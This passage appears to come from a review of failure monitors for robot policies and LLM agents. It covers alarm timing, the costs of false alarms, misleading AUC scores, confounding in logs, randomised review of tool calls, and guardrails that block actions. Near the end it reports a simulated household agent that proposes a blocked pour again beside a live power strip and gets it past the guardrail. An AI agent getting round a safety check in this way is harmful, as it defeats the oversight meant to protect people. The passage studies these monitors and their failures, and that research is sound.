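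| Model and setting | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate added noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong added noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

Continuing alone could recover 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 LIBERO-Plus failures. With the script also available, 34 were recoverable. Of these, 20 were recoverable only with the script, one only by continuing, and 13 by either response. For those 13, the script typically moved the horizon 40 steps later.

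The same script made matters worse in the last two rows, where Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had weakened the model by adding noise to the arm's movements. This is probably because many of these failures were bad luck, so another try from the same position often worked and the script only used up time. For π0.5, the script rescued as many failures as continuing did, but the median horizon came earlier, at step 70 instead of 90. Offering the script as an option can never make a run less recoverable, because the definition assumes that the operator picks the better response, but an alarm that always triggers the script removes that choice.

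The other 52 OpenVLA-OFT failures had no horizon under continuing, even at the earliest saved moments. Most were probably on task variants that the model could rarely solve, so even a well-timed alarm could save few of them unless it triggered a different response. A learned recovery procedure might rescue more of them than this fixed script. The horizon also depends on the time limit. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave π0.5's continuations a fresh time allowance, the horizon moved 30 steps later in the typical failure that had a horizon under both limits.

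### Late alarms

For the 14 failures that continuing could rescue, the median horizon was step 44. In runs where these events occurred, the horizon typically came 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before it dropped the object. A monitor that waits for a visible mistake may therefore raise the alarm too late. The steps-since-progress monitor counts how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks. It detected most of OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO-Plus failures, but on average only at step 133.

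When the response was to continue, every real monitor fired after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. The horizon comes so early that an alarm at a random step would also be late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore compare each monitor's timing with that of random alarms on the same runs.

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured a similar deadline on a physical robot. Its arm carries a box on a flat tray at full speed, and the run fails if the box falls off. They repeated each failing movement with an emergency stop at different times until they found the last moment when stopping kept the box on the tray. They score an alarm after that moment as a false positive, even though the run was going to fail.

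They found the deadline by repeatedly halving the search interval, which assumes that stopping works at every moment before the deadline and at none after it. This assumption seems reasonable for a sliding box but may not hold for more complicated responses. In 8 of 20 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied more closely, the recovery script's chance of success did not simply decline over the run.

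### The break-even false-alarm rate

Responding to an alarm can waste more than it saves, even when the alarm arrives in time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this tradeoff for stopping the run, resetting the scene and trying again. They used resets as the common unit and weighted running time so that the median successful run counted as 0.1 resets.

In this model, a failed run needs a reset whether the monitor stops it early or it runs out of time. A correct alarm therefore saves only the remaining running time, while a false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. The two balance when

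break-even false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × detection rate × time saved per detected failure / net cost of a false alarm,

where p is the base rate and both costs are in resets. The figures for steps-since-progress on OpenVLA-OFT work out as follows for 1,000 runs:

1. The base rate is 13.72%, so about 137 runs fail and 863 succeed.
2. The monitor detects 87.9% of the failures, or about 121. It fires at step 133 of 220 on average, which saves 87 steps. The median successful run takes 97 steps, so this is worth 87 × 0.1/97, or 0.090 resets per failure and 10.8 in total.
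3. A false alarm costs one reset, plus 0.297 for the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start. Against this, it cuts short a run that would have lasted another 54 steps, which saves 0.056. The net cost is 1.241 resets.
4. The savings pay for 10.8/1.241, or 8.7, false alarms. That is 1.01% of the 863 successful runs.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Its roughly 63 false alarms would add about 78 resets, while the monitor would save fewer than 11. Over the roughly 800 tasks completed, the net loss is 0.0835 resets per task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), 28% more than with no intervention. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had chosen the thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, so the monitors would have added more resets than they saved even if they had met that target.

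Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would not have much more room for false alarms. With OpenVLA-OFT, each correct alarm would save all 220 steps, equivalent to 0.227 resets, so it would take 5.7 correct alarms to offset one false alarm, which wastes the equivalent of about 1.3 resets. But 5.7 failures come with about 36 successful runs, and one false alarm in 36 is a rate of 2.8%. Across the two models, and depending on when the false alarms occur, the highest false-alarm rate at which the savings offset the losses ranges from 2.0% to 3.3%. The limit is low because there are many successful runs to interrupt for every failure, and because even the best alarm saves much less than the equivalent of one reset.

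### What a reset really costs

These results assume that a reset costs as much as ten successful runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried costs from two to twenty successful runs, and steps-since-progress still lost between 0.055 and 0.087 resets per task. If their calculation is extended to lower costs, the monitor would break even only if a reset cost less than about 0.8 of a successful run.

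Some real resets may be quick enough to make stopping worthwhile. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) timed a home-built arm that moves a cube between a table and a tray. A reset requested by the robot took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, while the median successful placement took 23.8 seconds. If these times replaced the assumed values and everything else stayed the same, stopping and resetting would be worthwhile unless a second of the person's attention were worth more than about two seconds of robot time. Some repairs took far longer, including one of 130 seconds after the robot knocked the cube out of reach.

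Telrandhe and Sharma also tested a rule that called a person after two failures in a row. The rule had little room to help, because placements right after a failure succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as the overall 28 out of 47. Five sessions are too few to rule out a moderate link between one failure and the next, but the result shows why an operator should check that a reset makes success more likely before requesting one.

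The cost model also leaves out damage, which is a serious omission for a robot that handles fragile objects or works near people. By the same calculation with the original cost values, steps-since-progress would break even if every failure left to run caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset and the alarm prevented it. All the failures in these simulations were timeouts, so the experiments can't show how often an alarm would come before something breaks.

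### Approved by detection scores, rejected on cost

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored five real monitors with different measures and compared the results. One monitor was steps-since-progress, another measured how jerky the commanded movements were, and a third measured how much π0.5's sampled movements differed from one another. The other two were versions of *SAFE* (2025), which predicts failure from a model's internal activity and sets its threshold using successful runs.

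Three of the measures were AUCs, calculated over the whole run, an early part of it, and the first 100 steps. The fourth, AUCPDT, comes from *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026). It combines the share of alarms that are correct with the fraction of a failing run that passes before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. The fifth was whether alarms came before the horizon. A monitor passed a measure if the 95% interval for its score was clearly better than a reference value.

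The comparison also included three decoys, fake monitors used to test whether a measure can distinguish good monitors from bad ones. The first was a clock that fired at a fixed step, regardless of what the robot was doing. The second was a reversed version of steps-since-progress, which gave its highest scores when the robot was moving normally. The third had access to the true outcome.

| Measure | Real monitors approved (of 15) | Clock (of 4) | Reversed monitor (of 4) | True outcome known (of 4) |
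|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, whole run | 15 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AUCPDT | 15 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| AUC, first 100 steps | 11 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Alarm before the horizon | 11 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| AUC, early part of the run | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cheaper than random alarms | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheaper than never intervening | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The real monitors passed the detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 cases, but no real monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 cases. The decoy that knew the outcome passed this second test every time, so passing was possible. Because the measures and test sets overlap, the figure of 61 of 75 describes these results and is not an estimate of how often detection scores mislead in general.

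The reversed monitor failed every detection measure but still beat random alarms on all four test sets. This may be because an alarm's effect depends on when it fires as well as on which run it interrupts, so a rule can beat random alarms through timing alone. As with Srinivasan and colleagues' coding monitor, beating random alarms did not show that the reversed monitor was better than no alarms.

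On OpenVLA-OFT, a fixed time limit led to fewer resets than steps-since-progress, a monitor that tracks the robot. Stopping every run that reached step 168 required only 0.0038 more resets per task than never intervening, a difference that could be due to chance. Steps-since-progress required 0.0835 more.

The real monitors did more harm than good, for different reasons. The steps-since-progress monitor fired late. The SAFE-style monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new tasks, for a loss of almost half a reset per completed task. The disagreement monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%. An ideal detector would be worth using at that rate, but this monitor fell short of ideal and did slightly more harm than good.

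When the thresholds were chosen to minimise cost on the validation data, five of eight combinations of monitor and response produced no alarms on the test runs. Sending the alarms to the recovery script instead of a reset helped more than choosing thresholds this way, and cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. But even with the recovery script, no real monitor was clearly better than never intervening on the two main sets of runs.

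### Run length as a false cue

All 262 failures lasted exactly 220 steps because the robot ran out of time. A score that only counts how long a run has lasted therefore separated finished runs perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 on every test split. It is useless as a warning, though, because it can't identify a failure until the successful runs have ended. The AUC of steps-since-progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues limited the comparison to an early part of each run.

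Other robot data have the same problem. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) scored recorded demonstrations. The defective ones ran to the time limit. A score based on the total distance moved had an AUC of 1.000 on the full recordings and 0.500 after the researchers cut them all to 324 steps. The evidence of failure remained after the cut, since the robot had let go of the bowl by step 324 in 91% of the defective demonstrations.

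A monitor can pick up this cue without anyone intending it. One version of *SAFE* adds a positive score at every step, so its total can only rise during a run. Its alarm threshold changes over time to allow for this, but an AUC based on each run's highest score ignores the threshold, so longer runs tend to rank higher.

Results on physical robots suggest that much of a high AUC may come from the time a failed run continues after it starts to go wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor had an AUC of 1.00 on LIBERO-Spatial. On a physical robot, the best AUC shown was 0.84, with false alarms on 13% of successful runs. The paper attributes the gap to a human operator stopping failing attempts early, which left only about two seconds of recording after things began to go wrong.

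### When failures are common or responses are cheap

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ran six evaluations on the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. In three of them, acting on the SAFE-style monitor's alarms did require fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction, 0.043, came where 34% of runs failed.

A monitor can still add resets when the base rate of failure is high. With the strongest noise, 58% of runs failed, and an ideal detector could have raised false alarms on about 10% of successful runs without adding resets. Steps-since-progress raised them on 9.7% but still added 0.26 resets per task, because it missed some failures and caught others late.

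A response less disruptive than a reset can change the result more. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on simulated household robots that plan 50 steps at a time and normally carry out the whole plan before looking again. The monitor predicts what the cameras should show if the plan is working. When the images don't match, the robot keeps moving while its model rewrites the rest of the plan, so no one has to reset anything. The success rate was 36.1%, compared with 27.6% for replanning about as often but at regular intervals. Better timing accounted for 3.9 of the 8.5 percentage points, and better rewriting and a memory of earlier progress accounted for the rest.

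Better detection led to better outcomes in Liu and colleagues' robot experiments. They disturbed the robots during tasks and compared ten detectors that triggered the same response, nearly all with false-alarm rates close to 5%. They counted a detection as timely only if the new plan could start before the last moment at which any of their tested repairs still worked. Timely detection rose from 37.9% of failures with the weakest detector to 77.9% with the strongest, and the robots' success rate rose from 31.0% to 47.6%. The detectors in between ranked in almost the same order on both measures. A detection score can therefore predict outcomes well when it counts only detections that leave enough time for the response and when false alarms do little harm.

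With the same alarm, the results still depended on the response. Rewriting the rest of the plan from scratch rescued 13.2% of the runs that would have failed, but caused 6.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. Keeping more of the old plan after a weak alarm, and less after a strong one, rescued 16.9% and caused 2.8% to fail.

*RoboRecover* (2026), another simulation benchmark, also found that two recovery methods worked better with a monitor than without one. When the monitor decided when to intervene, returning the robot to an earlier position succeeded in 77.0% of cases, and a short learned correction succeeded in 75.5%.

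On the physical robot that carries boxes, Shangguan and colleagues used an even milder response, slowing the arm as the estimated risk rose. In one example, the robot would have dropped the box 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With the monitor controlling the speed, it delivered the box in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. A false alarm would have delayed the delivery by a fraction of a second.

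## Why alarmed and unalarmed runs cannot simply be compared

In the household and robot experiments, researchers could restore a saved state and try more than one action from it. A company whose agent deals with real customers usually has only a log, with one outcome per run. In some runs an alarm fired and an intervention followed, and in the rest neither happened. Comparing the success rates of these two groups can give a badly wrong estimate of the intervention's effect, no matter how large the log is.

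Suppose an agent attempts 400 hard tasks and 600 easy ones. Without intervention, it succeeds on 20% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones. The alarm fires on every hard task and none of the easy ones, and the intervention raises success on the hard tasks to 35%.

| | Runs | Successes without the monitor | Successes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks (alarm and intervention) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 140 (35%) |
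| Easy tasks (no alarm) | 600 | 540 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 680 (68%) |

The intervention raised the success rate by 15 points among the runs that received it and by 6 points overall. But in the log, 35% of runs with an alarm succeeded, compared with 90% of runs without one, which makes the intervention look as if it lowered success by 55 points. Without the intervention, the alarmed runs would have been 70 points behind the others, and the comparison combines that gap with the intervention's effect (15 − 70 = −55).

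This bias is known as confounding by indication. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, traces it to a characteristic that influences both who receives a treatment and how they fare. Here that characteristic is the difficulty of the task. The better the monitor is at finding hard tasks, the worse the bias becomes. If the alarm fired on 400 runs at random, the two groups would be alike and the comparison would be fair. (The log also understates the monitor's accuracy, because a run that the intervention rescues looks like a false alarm.)

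An analyst can try to correct for difficulty by comparing runs with similar risk scores, but an imperfect score removes only part of the bias. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues simulated studies of patients on ventilators in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (2015). They gave an imaginary treatment more often to sicker patients and set it to multiply the odds of death by 0.6, which cuts a typical patient's risk from 35% to 24%. When high-risk patients were twice as likely as low-risk ones to receive the treatment, an unadjusted comparison estimated this multiplier at 1.0, meaning no effect. The estimate rose to 1.6, making the treatment look harmful, when high-risk patients were more than five times as likely to receive it.

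Sjoding and colleagues then simulated a treatment with no effect and adjusted for risk using a score with an AUC of 0.70. Even with the milder bias, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm. Studies with 10,000 patients made this error more often, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. A company with millions of logged runs could therefore be very confident of a false conclusion.

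A monitor with a fixed threshold makes adjustment even harder. Every run that scores above the threshold gets the intervention and no run below it does, so no treated run has an untreated run with the same score to compare it with. Runs just above and just below the threshold may still be similar enough to compare. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty with such logs: the actions were chosen by an earlier policy, not at random.

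### Before-and-after comparisons err in the other direction

An operator might instead compare each run before and after its alarm. This keeps the task the same but introduces regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose an agent's tool calls fail at random 20% of the time, and a monitor sends a warning whenever at least three of the last five calls have failed. The failure rate over the five calls before a warning is then at least 60%, but over the next five it will average 20%, even if the warning is blank.

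*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports the costs of chronically ill health insurance members over two consecutive years, when no programme to manage their illnesses was running. The most expensive fifth cost an average of about $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year, depending on their illness, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The average for the cheapest fifth rose from less than $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

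For measurements that follow a normal distribution, the expected change in a group chosen for its high values is

expected fall = C × σ × (1 − ρ),

where σ is the standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and C is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen group's average exceeds the overall average. For the highest fifth, C is 1.4. In Linden's simulation, where σ was $1,350, average costs in this group fell by about $1,417 when ρ was 0.25 and by $472 when it was 0.75. The formula can fall well short when the data are skewed, as costs and token counts usually are.

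A randomised trial shows how large this error can be. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, studied a programme in Camden, New Jersey, that sent nurses and social workers to patients who were often in hospital. Among patients in the programme, the share with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after joining than in the six months before. But patients could join only if they had a recent earlier admission, so the share started at 100% and could only fall. It fell about as far in the control group, where 61.7% of patients were back in hospital within 180 days, compared with 62.3% of those in the programme.

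Whether admissions appeared to rise or fall also depended on the choice of baseline. Patients in the programme were 29 points more likely to have an admission than they had been 12 to 18 months before joining. According to *Digital health tools and point solutions*, vendors still overstate their savings by recruiting people who have just had a heart attack and comparing their later costs with their costs in the year of the attack.

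Counting successes after an alarm is misleading too. In the example with 1,000 runs, 140 runs succeed after an intervention, but 80 of the hard tasks would have succeeded without it, so the net gain is only 60 successes. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* rejects this measure for the same reason.

### Splitting the AUC by task

The alarm in that example responds only to the difficulty of the task, not to how a particular attempt is going. Some of the monitors for coding agents seemed to work much like this. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested how far the problem extends, using large collections of runs in which the same agent attempted the same task several times.

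The AUC compares pairs made up of one failed run and one successful run. In some pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the others, the task or the model differs. If w is the share of pairs of the first kind, then

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × AUC for all other pairs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the web framework Django. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose that a predictor never looks at a run and simply gives each task its failure rate as a score, 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs:

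1. In 81 pairs, a failure on the hard task is matched with a success on the easy one, and the predictor orders them correctly.
2. In one pair, a failure on the easy task is matched with a success on the hard one, and the predictor gets the order wrong.
3. In the other 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half.

The pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, while the within-task AUC is 0.50. With 250 tasks of each kind instead of one, the pooled AUC would still be 0.90, but same-task pairs would shrink from 18% of all pairs to 0.07%. Similarly, in the coding data where Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated this share, at most 0.07% of pairs compared attempts by the same model at the same task, so a monitor's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task had almost no influence on its AUC.

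In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) derives the same formula for language models that solve mathematics problems, and notes that if a dataset contains only one attempt at each problem, w is zero and no AUC, however high, can show that a monitor detects bad attempts. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activity after four tokens. It had a pooled AUC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUC of 0.496.

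The next table shows what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found for their own predictor on about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models.

| Information used | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only how often the model fails this task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

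The within-task AUC in the last row is 0.500 by construction, since every attempt at a task gets the same score. A predictor can therefore reach a pooled AUC of 0.945 without any information about the current run. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the pooled AUC was about 0.66 to 0.67, but the within-task AUC stayed close to 0.50 even after twenty turns. EarlyEval, a published tool for predicting outcomes early, reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent had taken a step.

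Internal activity was little better as a source of early warnings. For the two models whose internal states the researchers could reconstruct, the average within-task AUCs were 0.509 and 0.513. A faint signal is still possible, since the data for one of the models ruled out a within-task AUC above roughly 0.55 but not one of 0.53.

Monitors did better later in a run and with weaker agents. Among 17 models on a set of assistant tasks, the within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in many ways besides ability, but the pattern suggests that results from small test agents may overstate how well a monitor will work on a capable agent.

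The point at which researchers score a run can also inflate the AUC. Several studies score a run after a fixed fraction of its total length, but nobody knows that length while the run is still going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces* and found an AUC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through the runs, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of each run. The run's final length alone gave an AUC of 0.614.

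### What a difficulty score is good for

A monitor that recognises only hard tasks gives little reason to retry a task with the same agent, as with the cold restarts of coding agents. In the 1,000-run example, a restarted run would have the same 20% chance of success. The imaginary intervention gained 15 points because it did something that a retry would not. A difficulty score can still help an operator decide when to hand a task to a stronger model or which tasks to attempt.

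Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses under fixed token budgets, aiming to solve as many tasks as possible. They simulated each attempt by drawing a recorded run of the task, with its actual token use and result. One policy took the tasks in turn. Another, which they call allocation, favoured tasks that seemed likely to be solved with few tokens. It started from another model's success rates and updated them as results came in. A third policy stopped runs when a monitor predicted failure after five turns.

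With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 2 million tokens, allocation solved 162 tasks on average, compared with 53 for taking tasks in turn and 173 for a policy that knew every task's true success rate. The monitor was tested with a different model, Laguna-XS.2, on 250 tasks. Depending on the budget, using the monitor to stop runs without allocation solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation did, and no more than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to allocation reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, but these differences could all be due to chance.

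They also simulated better monitors. Stopping runs improved on allocation alone only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor brought no improvement at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

The comparison favours allocation in some respects. The policy knew the average number of tokens each task used from the full records, which a new deployment would lack. Its prior success rates came from a model whose results on the same tasks correlated strongly (r = 0.86) with those of the model it was used on. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, where the prior rates came from a less similar setting, the policy solved 46 tasks with them and 53 without any prior information. Allocation also does well partly by leaving hard tasks until last, which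 doesn't help a customer who needs one of those tasks done. The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 apply only to stopping runs under these budgets.

Difficulty scores have been similarly useful for mathematics and science questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that a model's certainty about its next tokens separates easy questions from hard ones better than it separates right answers from wrong answers to the same question. They used certainty early in the response to decide how many answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. Compared with always generating 256 answers, this used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%.

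### A coin flip at every tool call

None of these analyses measures what an intervention does in a live run. The standard remedy for confounding is to assign the treatment at random. In the 1,000-run example, flipping a coin after each alarm to decide whether to intervene would leave about 200 hard tasks with the intervention and 200 without it. Their success rates would be about 35% and 20%, and the 15-point difference is the intervention's true effect.

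*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea within runs. Its main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop in which an agent looks up accounts and changes orders for customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, a coin flip determined whether the call ran directly or went to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. The reviewer saw the shop's rules and the conversation but couldn't query the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The agents ran on two smaller models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5.

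A single coin flip per run would also give a fair comparison, but only between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Flipping at each call produces reviewed and unreviewed examples of every kind of call, at every stage of a run. This per-call design comes from micro-randomised trials, which researchers developed to test repeated health interventions. Unlike prefix branching, it doesn't require restoring an earlier state, so in principle it also works where actions are hard to undo.

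### Three effects of a review

The effect of a review depends on what happens later in the run. Suppose an agent makes two tool calls and succeeds only if both are right. Each call independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a review always corrects a wrong call. Sawarni and colleagues define three quantities that differ even in this simple case.

| Quantity | Success rates compared | Effect |
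|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the first call, with later reviews still random | 90% and 72% | +18 points |
| Reviewing the first call, with no later reviews | 80% and 64% | +16 points |
| Reviewing both calls, compared with never reviewing | 100% and 64% | +36 points |

The first quantity is the effect of a review under the experiment's conditions. An operator who can do only one review needs the second, and one choosing a rule for whole runs needs the third, which Sawarni and colleagues call the policy gain.

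All three quantities rest on four assumptions:

1. The recorded outcome is the one that the recorded sequence of reviews would produce.
2. Given everything recorded so far, the decision to review doesn't depend on how the run would turn out. The coin flip guarantees this.
3. Each choice that the analyst wants to evaluate had some chance of occurring in the experiment.
4. Reviews in one run don't affect other runs. This could fail if, for example, several agents were selling from the same limited stock.

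Estimating the first quantity requires nothing more. Sawarni and colleagues predict each run's outcome with and without a review, then correct the predictions using the actual outcomes, weighted by the known probability of review. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs follow the policy of interest. In a run with ten calls, the chance that the coin sends none of them to review is 1 in 1,024, so about two in 2,280 such runs would have no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a review varies with features such as the proposed tool, earlier errors and the stage of the run. This adds a fifth assumption, that the model has the right form. If it doesn't, the estimates may be biased and their confidence intervals too narrow.

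### Many policies from one set of runs

Estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy generated is called off-policy evaluation. With a model of the effects, Sawarni and colleagues can correct every run for the differences between the coin's choices and those of the policy:

value of the policy = average of [outcome + sum over calls of (policy's choice − coin's choice) × effect of a review].

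A choice is 1 for a review and 0 for direct execution. The effect of each review is defined on the assumption that the policy controls all later calls.

In the two-call example, runs with random reviews succeed 81% of the time. To evaluate a policy of reviewing both calls, the analyst adds the effects of the missing reviews. Half of the runs lack a review of the first call, and adding one raises the success rate by 20 points when the second call is also reviewed. Half lack a review of the second call, and adding one raises the rate by 18 points on average. The total is 81 + 10 + 9 = 100%, as it should be. To evaluate a policy of never reviewing, the analyst subtracts the effects of the reviews that took place. The first review now adds only 16 points, since no second review follows, and the total is 81 − 8 − 9 = 64%. Because the effect of the first review changes with the policy, the analyst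 has to estimate the effects separately for each policy, but can use the same runs.

Sawarni and colleagues checked this method on nine policies for GPT-5 nano, each of which reviewed every call of only one type, such as order lookups. The randomised data came from ten runs on each of 228 tasks, or 2,280 runs. To estimate the gains directly, they ran the agent another 456 times under each policy. Both methods estimated a positive gain for all nine policies. Their confidence intervals always overlapped, and the direct estimate fell within the other method's interval for eight policies.

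This is good evidence against a large error but could easily miss a small one, because a success rate based on 456 runs has a standard error of about 2 points and the nine policies were all of the same simple kind. The savings are clearer, since checking the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs and each further policy would need another 456, while the same 2,280 randomised runs can be used for all of them. An operator considering only one policy would do better to test it directly, because that requires no model of the effects.

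The method can evaluate any rule that uses information recorded before each coin flip. If that information included a monitor's risk score, an operator could compare many alarm thresholds by their effect on final success. Sawarni and colleagues instead grouped calls by type, so their results show where review helps but don't measure how well any particular alarm works.

### Which calls benefited from review

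For GPT-5 nano in the simulated shop, reviews improved success both for calls that only read information and for calls that changed something. Reviews had a clear benefit for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but not for the one that changes payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing a read call had an average effect close to zero, although reviewing requests for account details seemed to help. All of these effects were measured with later reviews still assigned at random.

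A second experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which agents manage messages, contacts, reminders and settings. Each agent made 3,096 runs, which were scored with partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which turns a date and time into a timestamp, raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6), so a tool can be worth reviewing even when its group shows little average benefit.

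However, calls to the timestamp tool were one of 49 overlapping groups for which Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects in this experiment, and they did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect on any group, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. The interval for the timestamp tool corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while a simple correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001. Sawarni and colleagues treat such results as candidates for a new randomised trial, with the tool and the comparison chosen in advance.

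The estimates also cover only two fairly small agents, paired with a much stronger reviewer. A stronger agent may make fewer mistakes for the reviewer to correct, or may lose more when the reviewer is wrong. The reported effects leave out the cost of the reviews, so even a certain gain of 1.8 points might not justify them.

Randomisation also reveals only the average effect, not the numbers of recoveries and disruptions. A gain of 7 points could come from 7 recoveries and no disruptions per 100 runs, or from 20 recoveries and 13 disruptions. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* points out that we can't tell which is true from the success rates under the two actions. The paper could tell because it compared pairs of continuations from the same saved state, with the random element of the model's choices switched off. It used these pairs to train a rule for when a household agent that may have received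 outdated information should look again. On 300 test runs, the rule raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%.

### When the unreviewed action could do serious harm

Deciding by coin flip whether to review an action means deliberately letting some actions go ahead without a review. In a simulated shop, a wrong cancellation harms nobody. In a real shop, it may still be acceptable to randomise reviews of product searches or routine order changes that staff can reverse, especially since reviews can themselves do damage and nobody yet knows whether reviewing is better. But skipping a review at random is unacceptable if the review has a reasonable chance of preventing serious or irreversible harm, even if the experiment would be informative. This rules out randomising reviews when an agent is about to transfer a customer's savings, delete a hospital's records or change a drug dose.

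If such omissions are rare, the estimate is very noisy. When the operator reviews 95% of dangerous calls, for example, each unreviewed call has to represent 20 calls in the analysis. Leaving more calls unreviewed would reduce the noise but allow more of the harm that the reviews are meant to prevent.

A better option is to review every dangerous call and randomise only the others. The third assumption requires chance variation only in the choices the analyst wants to compare. The data can therefore show which of several policies works best, as long as all of them review the dangerous calls. But they can't show how much those mandatory reviews help, or how the agent would perform with no reviews, because every dangerous call in the data was reviewed.

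To learn that, the operator could randomise in a simulation with fake accounts and fake money. The simulation would have to be as realistic as one used for prefix branching. The operator could also randomise between two kinds of review, such as a stronger model and a person, if both are safe enough. This would show which is better but not whether either is needed. If the operator blocks the dangerous calls outright, they won't even be able to tell from the log which calls would have caused harm.

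## Guardrails that block or revise an agent's action

A guardrail is a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes and can block the action before it runs. Blocking is easiest to justify for dangerous calls that an operator can't leave to chance. But a block stops only one action, and the agent still has a task to finish. It may revise the action, give up, ask the user or try another route, so safety and task completion both depend on what it does next.

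*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The guardrail then rated the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, and let the agent pour next to the live strip. The run failed both the safety check and the task, although the guardrail's first alarm had been correct.

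### What agents do after a block

In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail passes a proposed call, blocks it or returns feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter. The agent can then revise the call and try again. If the call still fails after a fixed number of tries, the guardrail permanently blocks it and alerts a person. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives the agent more discretion. The guardrail's feedback doesn't indicate how serious the problem is, and the agent decides whether to refuse the task or propose a new call, which the guardrail checks again.

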